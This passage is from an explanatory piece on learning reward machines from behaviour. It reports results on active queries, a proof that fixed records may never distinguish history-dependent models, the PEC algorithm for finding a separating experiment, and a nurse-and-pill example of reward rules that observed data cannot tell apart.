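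For the patrol task, the active version started from 1,152 solutions that fit histories of up to six states. It made at most 250 queries each time it lengthened the histories by one state. By length 13, it had found the correct machine in 96.6% of 30 trials when it chose its queries using 200 candidates, and in 83.3% with 100. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 solutions remained. The active version needed only 292,000 pairs and took about one hour instead of two. In the warehouse task, using 100 candidates, it succeeded in all 15 trials by length 12.

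Getting these answers from a person would be harder. Even in the patrol world, which has only 16 squares, going from length 6 to length 13 can take 1,750 queries. Each query is about the person's behaviour after two different histories, and each answer must give exact probabilities. Shehab and colleagues call the method a foundational step rather than a complete practical solution, and suggest estimating the probabilities from demonstrations, as in their earlier work.

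A learned label also has to be a function of the recorded state, so the method can't recover events that don't affect that state, such as the night nurse's pill.

### When more data never helps

An observer with a fixed record can't choose which histories to look at. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that such a record may never settle which of two history-dependent models is right, however long it grows. The reason follows from Bayes' rule:

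odds after the data = odds before × P(data | model 1) / P(data | model 2)

If each record the policy can produce has the same probability under both models, the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change.

Visiting every node is not enough to prevent this, as Murjani and Patel show with a counterexample. At each step, an agent can wait or run, and it then sees "left" or "right". In one model, waiting gives a random result, while running always repeats the first result the agent saw. In the other model, both actions give random results. An agent that always waits visits every node of the first model, including the ones that remember "left" and "right". Its data still can't be used to tell which model is correct, because the models differ only in what happens when the agent runs. If the agent waits and sees "left", then runs and sees "right", that rules out the first model.

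Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm, PEC, that detects this problem before anyone collects data. It runs the two models side by side and follows every action the policy might take. If it reaches a pair of nodes where the models predict different results for one of those actions, it returns that pair and action. If it finds no such pair, no amount of data from the policy can separate the models. Running it again with more actions allowed then identifies the experiment needed to separate them.

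PEC agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models tested, and it processed a product of about a million node pairs in under five seconds. The basic version assumes the same actions are always possible under the policy. This assumption fails for a nurse who gives pills only in the morning, so the search would also have to track the nurse's rule.

Earlier guarantees for learning such models from fixed data assume that the data can distinguish the nodes. That assumption was false in three of Murjani and Patel's four test environments, but the experiment that PEC identified made it true in all three.

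In these small environments, random exploration did about as well as a designed experiment. But in a corridor of eight rooms with the decisive action at the far end, five random runs multiplied the odds by only about 1.15 on average (geometric mean), compared with about 1,000 for five designed runs. Choosing each action for what it will reveal immediately can also be a mistake. In one environment, the decisive experiment requires two different actions in order, and neither reveals anything by itself, so a method that looked only one step ahead never found it.

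### A nurse who never has a second chance

Murjani and Patel assume that the learner observes the outcome of each action, which can include a reward. Suppose a robot logs the scores for a nurse who gives a pill every morning and never in the evening. Two possible rules both score the first pill of the day +1, but a second pill would score −10 under one and +1 under the other. The log covers both nodes, because the patient goes from "due" to "done" every day, but it will fit both rules equally well unless someone gives a second pill.

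In IRL, the evidence comes from the nurse's choices instead. Murjani and Patel's theorem doesn't account for those choices because it assumes the policy is fixed and unrelated to which model is true. Choices can be safer evidence than scores. If a nurse could give an evening pill but repeatedly doesn't, the first rule becomes more likely without anyone having to take an overdose.

But the odds can also stay fixed in IRL. If two reward machines are policy-equivalent in the nurse's environment, every record of the nurse's choices is equally probable under both. Suppose the ward has only one visit a day, in the morning. The reward machine still moves between "due" and "done" every day, but the nurse never has to make a choice in "done". The nurse therefore behaves identically under the two rules, and even ten years of records would not change the odds.

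The methods above would still return a reward machine. Shehab and colleagues' search would find no histories that lead to different behaviour, so it would stop at one node, and a positive reward for every pill would fit. This machine is policy-equivalent to the true one on that ward, as the theorem guarantees. On a ward with two visits a day, a robot that maximised the recovered machine's reward would give two pills and score −9 under the true machine. Topper and colleagues' method could be set to use two nodes, but its prior would then favour a score of 0 for the second pill over −10 by six to one.

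The missing observation is an evening visit to a patient who has already had a pill. Suppose the two rules are equally likely at first and the nurse is noisily optimal with a temperature of 1. The nurse would give the second pill less than 0.01% of the time under the first rule and 73% of the time under the second. If the nurse withholds it once, the odds become 3.7 to 1 in favour of the first rule. After three such evenings, they are 51 to 1. The hospital could also ask the nurse what they would do on such a visit.

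PEC compares two models that a person has already written down, so someone still has to suspect that a second pill might be harmful. Murjani and Patel leave open how to check a record against a whole class of models. An observer who has considered only the rule that every pill is good has no other model to compare it with, and so no reason to arrange an evening visit.
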